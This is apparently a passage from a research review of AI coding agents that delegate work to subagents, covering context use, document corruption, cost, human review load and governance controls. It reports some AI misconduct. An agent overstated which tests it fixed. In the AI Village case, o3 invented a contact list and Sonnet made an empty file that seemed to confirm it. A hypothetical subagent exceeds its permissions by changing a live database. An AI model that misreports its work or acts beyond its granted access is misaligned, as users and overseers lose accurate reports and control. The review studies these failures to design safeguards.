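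| Single agent that keeps track of subtasks and variables | 27.9% | 1.5 points |
| Planner and new subagents, exchanging ordinary text | 33.7% | 5.8 points |
| Full system, exchanging data objects and structured reports | 38.4% | 4.7 points |

On these figures, splitting the task within one context barely helped, adding 1.5 points, or about two tasks in 127. Using separate agents with clean contexts added 5.8 points, but that step also introduced a planner that never writes code, which may explain part of the gain. Passing data directly instead of describing it also helped more than splitting within one context. Fei and colleagues give no error ranges for these differences.

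Their direct evidence that long contexts do harm is weaker. In a pilot with CodeAct on 50 airline tasks, runs with longer contexts failed more often on the easy and hard tasks, but not on the medium ones. Runs that go badly also produce more errors and retries, which lengthen the context, so the failures may have caused the long contexts.

In FeatureLoop, by contrast, agents kept their whole conversation and still gained 11.3 points from working in stages. One possible reason is that they had to finish responding to one request before they saw the next, whereas CodeDelegator's single-agent version managed its own list and could drift between subtasks. The tasks and models also differed. To separate the effects of staging and clearing context, researchers would have to run the same coding tasks with the requirements given at once or in stages, and with the context kept or cleared between stages.

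Clearing the context also discards information. When a new subagent retries a failed subtask, its only information about the earlier attempt is the diagnosis and whatever the main agent added to the specification. Fei and colleagues accept this loss because they think the full record would do more harm. They don't report how often retries succeeded, so their success rate can't be compared with FeatureLoop's 15.4%.

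### Errors that stay in the files

A clean context does not remove mistakes already in the work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research had models edit the same documents repeatedly, with a new session for each edit. After 20 edits, the best three models had damaged about a quarter of the content.

The experiment needs no reference answers because each edit comes with a second instruction that reverses it. In one case, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. A new session then merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If neither session makes a mistake, the merged ledger matches the original.

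Ten such pairs make up the 20 interactions. After each pair, a program compares the document with the original by meaning rather than wording. In a recipe, "0.2 kg of butter" matches "200 g" but not "800 g".

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. Each session also includes related documents that are unnecessary for the edit.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
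|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

About 80% of the loss came from a few bad round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while the models made many other edits almost perfectly. The chance of at least one such large error within 20 interactions ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55% for GPT-5.4. There is good reason to check after every step, because one large error is easier to detect and undo than many small ones. However, the best models were more likely to alter content than to delete it, so a check that only counts entries would miss much of the damage.

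Python was the main exception. Of the 19 models tested, 17 scored at least 98% on Python files after 20 interactions, which is Laban and colleagues' threshold for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The Python result is encouraging for code, but it measures whether the original content survives, and implementing a feature request means adding something new. In FeatureLoop, agents had to change the code's behaviour at every stage, and they broke 11.4% of the requirements that had been working. An agent that restores files well can still put new code where it interferes with an existing feature.

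Microsoft Research's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and at under 1% for Python. The test does not measure whether a model completes its task or satisfies a user, and its simple tools do not represent commercial systems.

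Microsoft Research also says that current products can reduce the damage by checking the work and using tools made for the field. That is plausible, but DELEGATE-52 did not test it. It did test simple tools for reading and writing files and running code, and they made the results slightly worse. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 with them.

### What a clearer brief changes

Each step in a sequence needs a brief, and the main agent has to judge the result before the next step starts. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested whether a more explicit brief improves the work or makes it easier to judge. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code on a practice web service of about 600 lines.

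There were ten small tasks of five kinds: failing tests, validation bugs, missing tests, tidying code and updating documentation. Schmalbach gave them to the agents with three kinds of prompt:

- An ordinary request, such as a bug report saying that a user can't sign up with a plus sign in an email address (30 runs).
- A "delegation contract" that also lists the files the agent may change, the commands it may run, the tests it should pass and the evidence it should return (30 runs).
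- The same contract with a fixed template for the final report (4 runs).

All 64 runs passed tests that the agents had not seen, and no agent changed a file outside its task. A clearer brief therefore could not have improved correctness.

The reports did change. Agents listed the changed files with reasons in 7% of runs with an ordinary request and in 93% with a contract. They stated known limitations in none of the runs with an ordinary request and in 80% with a contract. They included a section on remaining risks only with the template, in all four runs.

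Three AI reviewers scored each piece of work without being told which prompt had produced it. Their average score for the evidence supplied rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. The score rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. The runs with contracts used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer.

The sample is large enough to show that agents supply evidence when the brief asks for it, but not that contracts leave correctness unchanged in general. With 30 independent runs per prompt, a true failure rate of nearly 10% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty, and these runs were not fully independent because agents repeated the same ten tasks. On harder work, a list of permitted files or a precise acceptance test might prevent mistakes that agents don't make on tasks this easy.

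The review scores also call for caution. The reviewers were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models whose work they judged, and reports written to a contract are easy to recognise. An AI assistant from the same family also ran the study and drafted the paper. Schmalbach discloses this and recommends repeating part of the review with human reviewers. With only four runs, the template's perfect scores justify no more than further testing.

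When specifications are worked through in sequence, the practical benefit is a better basis for deciding whether to continue. In one run with an ordinary request, the agent reported that it had fixed four failing login tests when only two had been failing. The code was correct, but two of the three reviewers noticed the mistake and lowered their scores. A main agent that reads only the summary cannot catch such an error, so the brief should also ask for the test output.

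### When a sequence should help

Working in sequence is most likely to help when an agent can finish one specification without redoing it for the next. The failures in FeatureLoop support this. On the nine tasks that no model solved, 35 of 108 failures came from parts of the program holding conflicting versions of the same information, for example because each kept its own copy. On tasks that at least one model solved, this was the main cause of only 4 of 155 failures. Nine tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest keeping specifications together when they govern the same data.

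Specifications that interact a little can still be handled one at a time if the agent knows the full list from the start. FeatureLoop's staged agents did not see later requirements in advance, so they couldn't plan for them. A developer who already has the whole list can show it to the agent first, then ask for one item at a time. This combination might keep the benefit of staging and avoid some rework, but Feng and colleagues didn't test it.

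The check after each step also has to test what the user will use. In 198 of FeatureLoop's 263 final failures, the agent either left out such a check or tested a substitute. In one case, the agent tested an internal merge routine, which worked, while the live service kept using the old code.

Schmalbach's pilot includes a simple way to check whether a test works, which is to break the code it covers and see if the test fails. Two of the pilot's tasks asked the agent to write missing tests, one of them for rejecting altered login tokens. For that task, a program then removed the code that verifies a token's signature and confirmed that the new test failed. The tests from all 12 runs on the two tasks caught the planted fault. For the password reset, a developer could remove the 30-minute limit and see whether the token-expiry test fails.

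Running the earlier tests again after each step matters more as the list grows. Suppose that each new step has a 1% chance of breaking any one earlier specification, independently of the others. With *n* specifications, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 combinations of an earlier specification and a later step, so the chance that nothing breaks is

0.99^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

For four specifications this is about 94%, and for ten it is about 64%. Running every test so far after each of ten steps takes 55 test runs instead of 10. If the tests are automated, this usually takes little extra time, and it shows which step caused a failure while the change is still easy to undo.

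The order of the steps can also matter, because earlier tests catch only the conflicts they cover. In the password reset, an agent that builds the audit log before the rate limit can't yet test whether the log records rate-limited requests. If the limiter later keeps refused requests out of the log, the old log test still passes.

If the agent builds the rate limit first, it can include such a request in the log test and find the missing entry at once. It should keep that test and rerun it after every later change to the reset code.

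## Effects on cost, speed and human review

Delegating routine work to a cheaper model can cut the cost of a coding task by more than 60% but make the user wait longer. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) measured both effects in the same runs. Neither effect changes how much code a human reviewer has to read. A limit on delegation or a rule about splitting tasks can therefore improve one measure of productivity and worsen another.

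### Three measures of productivity

Cost per accepted change is what a team spends on model use, including failed attempts, divided by the number of changes it merges. Elapsed time is how long the agents take to produce code that is ready for review. Reviewer time is how long people spend reading and judging that code.

The password reset example shows how these can conflict. Suppose a reviewer needs 8 minutes to open each pull request and recall the surrounding code, plus 32 minutes to read the whole feature, however the team divides it.

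| Method | Cost per attempt | Attempts accepted | Cost per accepted feature | Elapsed time | Reviewer time per accepted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four subagents, one pull request | $6.00 | 75% | $8 | 20 minutes | 53 minutes |
| One agent, one pull request | $3.00 | 75% | $4 | 45 minutes | 53 minutes |
| One agent, four pull requests | $3.60 | 90% | $4 | 50 minutes | 71 minutes |

Banning subagents halves the cost, but the team waits more than twice as long for the code. Splitting the single agent's work into four pull requests raises the acceptance rate and leaves the cost per accepted feature at $4. But reviewers spend a third more time per accepted feature, because they spend the 8 minutes on each of four pull requests instead of one. At these acceptance rates, the split would save reviewer time only if total reading time fell from 32 minutes to less than 16.

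### The Orchestrator's Tax

A depth cap would not have prevented the main problem in a coding session that Garg (2026) describes in *The Orchestrator's Tax*. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code to restructure part of a .NET codebase. The main agent started four subagents at once. Three of them took about 12, 5.5 and 7 minutes, and the fourth was still running when Garg checked. Running the first three in sequence would have taken about 25 minutes, so delegation did save time.

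While the subagents worked, the main agent suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool returned one subagent's full transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, instead of a short status report. A second check did the same. Garg found the session harder to follow than the code, so he stopped the work and asked the main agent to criticise its own delegation.

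The main agent answered that these checks had used more tokens than all the work the four subagents duplicated. Garg had no token counts for individual calls and treats this ranking as a hypothesis. The transcripts and running times are more reliable because they don't depend on the agent's judgement of its own mistakes.

Under the usual pricing, text added to the main agent's context keeps adding to the token bill, although Garg describes the bill as a one-time expense and the clutter in the context as the lasting harm. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, explain that the harness resends the whole context to the model at every call, most of it at the reduced rate for reused text. At the prices they list for Claude Sonnet 5.5, adding a 40,000-token transcript costs 11 cents and each later call adds 0.44 cents, for a total of 55 cents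 after 100 more calls. Two such transcripts would cost about a dollar, which could easily be less than the cost of the four subagents' own work. The harm to the main agent's attention may matter more, but Garg did not measure it.

Garg found two other problems in the session. Two subagents had different tasks in the same part of the code, so both had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before they could start. Another subagent ran `git stash`, a command that temporarily removes uncommitted changes, while others were writing to the same folder. Nothing broke, but the command could have removed another agent's unfinished work.

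Garg then added four rules to the project's standing instructions:

- Prefer two to four subagents at a time, and consider merging tasks before starting five or more.
- Don't fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question about progress.
- Don't run git commands that affect the whole repository while several agents are working.
- If two tasks need the same files, consider combining them.

The session already complied with the first rule, since it had four subagents, all apparently at depth 1. The other rules address what went wrong more directly. The last rule also limits splitting by specification, because four subagents building the password reset would each have to read the authentication code.

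Garg also considered requiring his approval before the main agent started any subagents. He decided against it because it would have slowed every session, and he expected to start approving the requests automatically. He required approval only for large batches and when it was unclear which agent owned a file. The rules come from a few sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, and Garg warns against treating the numbers as universal.

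### Saving money without a subagent

Rereading existing context becomes the largest expense in long sessions. Park and colleagues attribute 73% of the cost to it in the longest sessions from real users. Subagents avoid some of this expense, but a harness can also reduce it for a single agent.

To estimate the possible saving, Park and colleagues identified which earlier steps each step depended on, then recalculated the cost as if the agent had kept only those steps. The saving was 2% in the shortest sessions and 30% in the longest. These are upper limits because the calculation used the finished record of each run, which shows what was needed later, and an agent in the middle of a task doesn't have that information.

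A method that summarised the agent's steps during the task saved less. It grouped neighbouring steps by type, such as searching or testing, and replaced every six groups with a short summary. On 100 coding tasks, this lowered the average cost by about 6%, although the agent made 9% more tool calls, partly to recover information that the summaries had left out. Combining several such techniques reduced costs by between 4% and 20%, depending on the model and coding benchmark, with a slight loss of accuracy overall. The financial case for subagents is therefore weaker if the harness already manages a single agent's context well.

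### Cheaper models for routine work

Subagents can save much more money when they run on a cheaper model. In Delegent, which Gu and Lin built on Claude Code, the main agent runs on GPT-6.1 Sol and the subagents run on a small model that fits on one graphics card. The main agent has a short instruction to hand over work that needs many tool calls, such as searching the code and running tests, and to do the main coding itself.

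The comparison system was Claude Code, which used GPT-6.1 Sol for everything, including its subagents. The costs below include use of the small model, Qwen3.8-27B, at the price an outside provider would charge.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved, Sol for everything | Solved, Qwen subagents | Cost per task, Sol for everything | Cost per task, Qwen subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 46 | 46 | $0.24 | $0.14 |
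| SWE-bench Pro | 75 | 63 | 63 | $0.62 | $0.27 |
| DeepSWE | 50 | 29 | 29 | $2.11 | $0.81 |

On DeepSWE, the cost per solved task fell from $3.64 to $1.39. But the median task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and the short tasks in SWE-bench Verified took about twice as long. Gu and Lin ran the small model on their own hardware, so faster hardware could reduce the delay.

Delegation saved more on longer tasks. On tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol alone made fewer than 25 model calls, delegation typically reduced its cost to about 60% of what it was without delegation, but increased the cost on 11% of those tasks. On tasks that needed more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter and never rose. These figures exclude the cost of the small model.

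The small models could rarely complete a whole task alone. On a sample of 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five and the even smaller MiniCPM5-2B solved none. As a subagent, Qwen made about 24 code searches per task, read about 30 files or parts of files, and ran the tests 12 times. The main agent could check most of what Qwen returned by opening a file or running a test. This may explain why Qwen did so little harm, whereas Wang and Mannby's weaker subagents misled a strong main agent about forged documents.

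Gu and Lin also tested the instruction and the choice of model separately. Each cell gives the number of DeepSWE tasks solved out of 50, then the charge for GPT-6.1 Sol as a share of the original cost.

| Model running the subagents | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 (100%) | 34 (60%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 (55%) | 29 (33%) |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 (51%) | 30 (34%) |

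Gu and Lin attribute about three-fifths of the saving to the instruction, which lowers the cost from 100% to 60% before the cheaper model lowers it to 33%. This split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the model first lowers the cost to 55%, and the instruction then lowers it to 33%, so the model accounts for two-thirds of the saving. The instruction seems to matter most with the weakest model, which solved eight more tasks when the main agent did the main coding itself. However, the experiment had only 50 tasks, so a small loss in quality could have gone undetected.

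These results are a good argument against banning subagents altogether. They also qualify Anthropic's advice to consider moving work back into the main agent, because here the saving came from moving routine work out of it. They don't justify deeper nesting, since Delegent needs only one layer. They don't support giving each specification its own subagent either, because Delegent divides the work by type and keeps one main agent responsible for how the specifications fit together.

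### Whether smaller pull requests fare better

Splitting a task by specification can also produce smaller pull requests. In *Anti-patterns*, Willison recommends several small ones over one big one, and says developers should review their agents' code before asking anyone else to. This advice is a practitioner's opinion, and studies of merge rates only partly support it.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset. Maintainers merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. Larger changes were less likely to be merged, even after the analysis controlled for which agent wrote them and whether anyone had reviewed them.

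Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found a weaker pattern in the same dataset. The number of files and directories changed had no significant association with merging. Each additional commit (a saved set of changes) was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, a drop of less than one percentage point for a pull request with an average chance of merging. The number of commits is also a poor measure of a pull request's original size, because authors usually add commits when they respond to reviewers' objections.

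The evidence on mixed purposes is even less direct. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in early 2025 with the same number written by people. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the human-written ones. In hand-classified samples, 39.9% of the agent-assisted pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human-written ones. Both samples contained only merged pull requests, so they can't show whether maintainers reject mixed-purpose ones more often.

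A purpose also differs from a specification. The most common combinations of purposes paired tests with a new feature, a bug fix or a restructuring. Splitting those would separate a specification from the tests that check it, which is the opposite of what the splitting rule is meant to do.

Reviewers rarely name size as the reason for a rejection. Of the 92 rejected agent-assisted pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined, three were rejected for being too large, and 59 had no explanation. A commenter on one of the three wrote that smaller pull requests would replace it because they would be easier to review. In a separate sample of 30 rejections, Nachuma and Zibran found ten disagreements about design and seven incomplete solutions. Splitting a task might make an incomplete piece easier to notice, but it would not settle a disagreement about design.

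Small changes may also do better simply because they are easier. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied 9,428 agent-written pull requests in Python repositories and found that narrow, well-defined tasks generally had higher merge rates. In the Kiln repository, a change to the test configuration by OpenAI's Codex took about a day to merge, while a broader change by the same agent took about two weeks and several revisions. The two changes differed in difficulty as well as size, so splitting the broader one would not necessarily have made each part as easy as the test configuration change. A fair test would take changes that each meet several specifications and randomly assign each change to be submitted as one pull request or several.

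Merge rates are a poor measure of reviewer time because many pull requests receive no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found none on 61.38% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that sometimes merge without review skipped it for 69% of agent-written tests, 41% of restructurings and 25% of bug fixes, apparently because they judged some changes less risky. A high merge rate for narrow changes may therefore partly reflect less scrutiny. This selective review also suggests a benefit of splitting, since a reviewer can give a risky change more attention when it arrives separately from harmless ones.

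### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on reviewer workload. It follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

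Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effects of company-wide changes. The researchers' main estimate of the increase linked to AI use is a factor of 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the company did not reach its target by splitting work into smaller pieces. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while output grew about 1.7-fold. The tool cost of each pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

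| Measure of review | Before the target (early 2025) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer.

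He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it declined from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would not capture many defects and maintenance problems. A merge is also weaker evidence of quality when people review fewer of the changes.

The same strain may be more widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other pull requests. This could mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that the code needs fewer corrections.

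Splitting tasks could make each review easier but still overload reviewers. If the company had divided every pull request in two, its total would have grown 6.2-fold instead of 3.1-fold. With the same reviewers and the same share of pull requests going to them, each person's load would have been about four times the baseline. Reviewers who already commented on only about three pull requests a month might have approved many of the extra ones without comment.

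Separate reviews can also make interactions between changes harder to notice. A reviewer who sees the password reset's rate limit in one pull request and its audit log in another may approve both without noticing that requests refused by the rate limit are never logged. A reviewer of the second pull request might find the fault by checking the code already in the repository, but would need a reason to look there.

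He and colleagues did not vary delegation depth or the number of specifications per task, so their results don't show how either rule affects review. A limited search found no field study that varied either one. A company could test the splitting rule by randomly assigning comparable tasks to one pull request or several, then recording total review time and the defects that people find later. It could test depth limits in the same way, but would also have to record how many layers of delegation the agents used.

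Willison points out that agents can easily divide code into separate commits, which offers a compromise. For the password reset, an agent could submit one pull request with a commit for each specification. The reviewer could read the rate limit and the audit log separately, check how they work together, and would need to recall the surrounding code only once.

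## Delegation limits in governance frameworks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, recommends narrower permissions for subagents, better records of handoffs, and caps on how many subagents run at once. It sets no limit on delegation depth and doesn't require anyone to split tasks. The recommended controls mostly limit damage and show who was responsible for it, which a company may want even if fewer layers of delegation don't make the code more accurate.

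Five researchers at Gradient Institute wrote the framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The framework carries the name of the country's AI Safety Institute, but its publication does not commit the government to any course of action. Reid and colleagues describe the controls as a selection that each organisation can weigh against its own risks and costs.

Governance frameworks can sort systems by who governs the agents. If one company controls a coding agent and all its subagents, the company can apply every control itself. If several organisations' agents contribute to the same open-source codebase, the organisations need shared rules. On the open internet, an agent may deal with others that follow no common rules at all. A tree of agents can therefore need different controls in different settings, even at the same depth.

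### Risks in a delegation chain

Reid and colleagues do not list delegation depth as a risk factor, but several of the factors they do list arise whenever one agent delegates to another. The table shows how five of them apply to the password reset.

| Risk factor | Possible fault | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange free-form text | A brief asks for "the usual limit" without giving the number | A fixed format with required fields |
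| Nobody checks the combined result | Each piece passes its tests, but the site doesn't log refused requests | A check of the final code against the user's original request |
| Agents assume that other agents' requests are authorised | The main agent changes a live database because a subagent asked it to | A new check of authority before each sensitive action |
| Information is spread over many contexts | Only one transcript explains why the limiter runs first | A log of the whole chain, with an ID for each running agent |
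| Agents work faster than people can review | A tired reviewer approves all four pieces unread | A maximum workload for each reviewer, and planted errors to test whether reviewers notice |

An example in the framework shows how a fixed format helps. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without specifying a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a fixed format, the booking agent would see two empty fields and ask for the missing details.

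A form can still contain the wrong information, and two agents may understand a field such as "deadline" differently. For a coding task, one useful field would hold the user's complete list of specifications, copied word for word.

### Caps on agents and the evidence behind them

A subagent may keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to its subagents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. They also recommend caps on the number of subagents running at once, the rate of API calls and resource use, but give no figures.

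None of these caps limits the number of delegation layers. A chain of ten agents, each waiting for the next, would comply with a cap of 20 running agents and with the similar caps in coding products.

The advice on task design is to consider whether a fixed workflow could do the job without an autonomous agent, and to give each agent an explicit role. A company could follow both recommendations and still give one agent all four password-reset specifications.

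The evidence that Reid and colleagues cite concerns handoffs and checking. Cemri and colleagues attribute roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. Barrak examined a sequence of three agents that plan, carry out and criticise the work. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. These results are a reason to check a plan before delegating it, but the study provides little evidence about layers of delegation because the sequence had a fixed length.

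*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also cited in the framework, tested more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A reviewer subagent may therefore catch fewer mistakes than its separate context suggests, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews.

One case in the framework comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

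These agents worked as peers, so a depth cap would not have helped. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. The case also shows that the advantage of keeping work in files is limited, because a file can preserve a false claim as easily as a correct result.

### A subagent with too many permissions

The case for narrowing permissions doesn't depend on how often agents make mistakes. Reid and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both recommend that a subagent receive only the permissions its own piece of work needs. In the nested password reset, the permissions could narrow like this:

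| Permission | Main agent | Records and compatibility subagent | Audit-log subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the authentication code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the logging code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run tests on a practice database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the login tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the live database | Yes | No | No |
| Open a pull request | Yes | No | No |

The audit-log subagent needs three of the main agent's six permissions. If it inherits all six and its code fails because the live database has no table for the log, it might create the table itself, although the user asked only for a code change to review. With only the three permissions it needs, that attempt would fail and the subagent would have to report the problem.

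The subagent could still ask the main agent to create the table. If the main agent assumes the request is legitimate and creates it, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own authority on behalf of one that lacks it. To prevent this, the harness should check, immediately before the main agent changes the live database, whether the user has allowed such changes.

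Checking an agent's permissions only at the start of a task is not enough, because they can change. In another of the framework's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it agrees to a purchase above the new limit.

The general rule is

permissions of a subagent = permissions of its parent ∩ permissions its work needs,

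where ∩ means that a permission must appear in both sets. Under this rule, permissions can stay the same or shrink at each layer, but they can't grow. However, an agent in the middle must hold every permission that its own subagents will need. The records and compatibility subagent can edit both the logging code and the login tests, even if it only writes briefs. An extra layer may therefore add an agent with broader access than its own work requires.

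Tomašev and colleagues address part of this problem with separate rules about which permissions an agent may pass on. If an agent can use a permission competently but cannot judge whether another agent can, it would have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

Narrow permissions limit the harm a subagent can do outside its task, but they don't make its code correct. The audit-log subagent could still write a log that misses refused requests.

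### Responsibility and verification along a chain

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. This transfer becomes difficult when agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, because A may have no agreement with C, and B may not want to reveal who C is.

The proposed solution is for B to monitor C and send A a cryptographically signed report on the result, including measures such as a quality score and the resources used. A then has to judge only whether B is good at monitoring, perhaps by relying on an independent body's certification of B's methods.

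This makes B answerable for what it reports, but a signed report can still be false. Reid and colleagues likewise note that signed logs show that an organisation vouched for a record, not that the recorded action took place. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, strong models that could not see the source nearly always repeated a misled agent's conclusion. Signing those reports would have identified the misled agent, but the error would still have spread.

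"Contract-first decomposition" requires a check of each piece, and Reid and colleagues add a check of the whole result against the user's request. Coding tasks need both, because code from parallel agents in ParallACT often passed each agent's own tests but failed when combined.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the response to a failed check should depend on whether the work is reversible. The system can automatically reassign reversible work, such as an edit on a separate branch. If the work is irreversible and the stakes are high, the system should stop or ask a person. Deleting records from a live database without a backup would be one example.

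### A code-review agent without subagents

A policy for one kind of agent can be much more specific than a general framework. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that developers write down what an agent may do before they build it. One of its examples is an agent that reviews pull requests.

| Part of the policy | Rule for the code-review agent |
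|---|---|
| Allowed without approval | Read the changes, run static analysis and look up the style guide |
| Allowed with a developer's approval | Post comments on the code |
| Never allowed | Merge pull requests, modify protected branches or change the build and release settings |
| Stop | When someone closes or merges the pull request, or the developer dismisses every suggestion |
| Subagents | None |
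| Records | Each draft comment, the line and rule it refers to, and the developer's response |

This policy sets a maximum delegation depth of 0 for one job. It has no escalation rule, but Arora and colleagues provide one in their other example, a hospital system that prepares patients for discharge. There, a main agent coordinates three subagents and must refer a conflict to a clinician if a set number of attempts fail to resolve it. A coding team could use the same rule when two subagents disagree about where to put the rate limiter.

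The code-review policy is only an illustration, because the agent fails the test that Arora and colleagues apply before writing a policy. Its steps are mostly predictable, its input is structured, and it needs to read only one repository. The expected gain is also too small, so they recommend a simpler system that prompts a model without giving it an agent's autonomy.

The same test is relevant to splitting tasks by specification. Arora and colleagues reject multi-agent designs chosen for a neat division of work rather than a demonstrated benefit. They also require developers to choose a measurable target in advance. For the hospital system, the target is a reduction of at least 20% in discharge delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. A coding team could set a similar target for accepted changes before it allows a second layer of subagents.

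Arora and colleagues developed these methods with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested them on real systems. Their examples show how to write a clear limit but offer no evidence that a particular limit reduces errors.

### Why accountability is a separate argument

The error-rate argument for a depth cap is that fewer layers lead to fewer mistakes. Experiments have found lower scores with nested delegation on some tasks, though not yet on software. The accountability argument is that a shallow chain makes it easier for people to find the cause of a mistake and identify who must answer for it. This could be true even if shallow chains produced as many mistakes as deep ones.

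If the log links each agent to its parent and to the code it wrote, an investigator can trace a faulty line in the 85-agent tree with a depth of three and a fan-out of four by reading four transcripts, from the agent that wrote the line up to the main agent. A flat tree with 84 subagents also has 85 agents, but the same trace takes only two transcripts. Without those links, the investigator may have to search all 85 transcripts in either tree.

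In this example, the two extra layers add two transcripts to the search, while missing records can add more than 80. A deep chain with saved briefs, recorded permissions and an ID for each agent may therefore be easier to audit than a shallow chain without them. Even in a flat tree, if all the subagents commit through the developer's account, the developer appears in the history as the author of all the code.

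Faults caused by interactions between components take longer to trace. If two subagents on different branches of the deep tree write a rate limiter and an audit log that don't work together, the investigator may need to read seven transcripts instead of four. The investigator may also find that each subagent made a reasonable choice and that no single step caused the fault. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to named roles in advance, so that somebody is accountable for the merged code regardless of what is in the logs.

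Even complete records have limits. The reasoning a model writes down does not always match what determines its actions, and a person may struggle to understand dozens of linked transcripts. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished runs and measuring how accurately and quickly they can reconstruct what happened. Running this test on the same tasks at different delegation depths would show how much a depth cap helps accountability, but the framework contains no such results.

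### Voluntary advice and binding rules

Reid and colleagues offer voluntary advice and make no policy recommendations. Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent "must" restrict the permissions it passes on, but this is a requirement of their proposed design, not a legal duty. Arora and colleagues' policies would bind only the teams that adopted them.

Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1, a standard for assessing AI agents, requires logging of the whole delegation chain. Organisations must keep these logs to conform to the standard, but this is not a legal requirement. It concerns records rather than the number of delegation layers.

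Reid and colleagues also draw on official guidance from Singapore and Australia, a list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), and work on agent identity by South and colleagues. They cite these sources for controls such as separate agent identities and narrower permissions, but not for a numerical limit on delegation depth. The framework does not survey depth rules and leaves questions of law to legal scholars and regulators, so such a limit may still exist in those sources or elsewhere.

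A numerical limit on delegation depth would be hard to enforce between organisations. The maintainers of an open-source project can read a contributor's pull request, but they can't see how many layers of agents produced it. To apply the limit, they would need records from the contributor and would have to trust or verify them.
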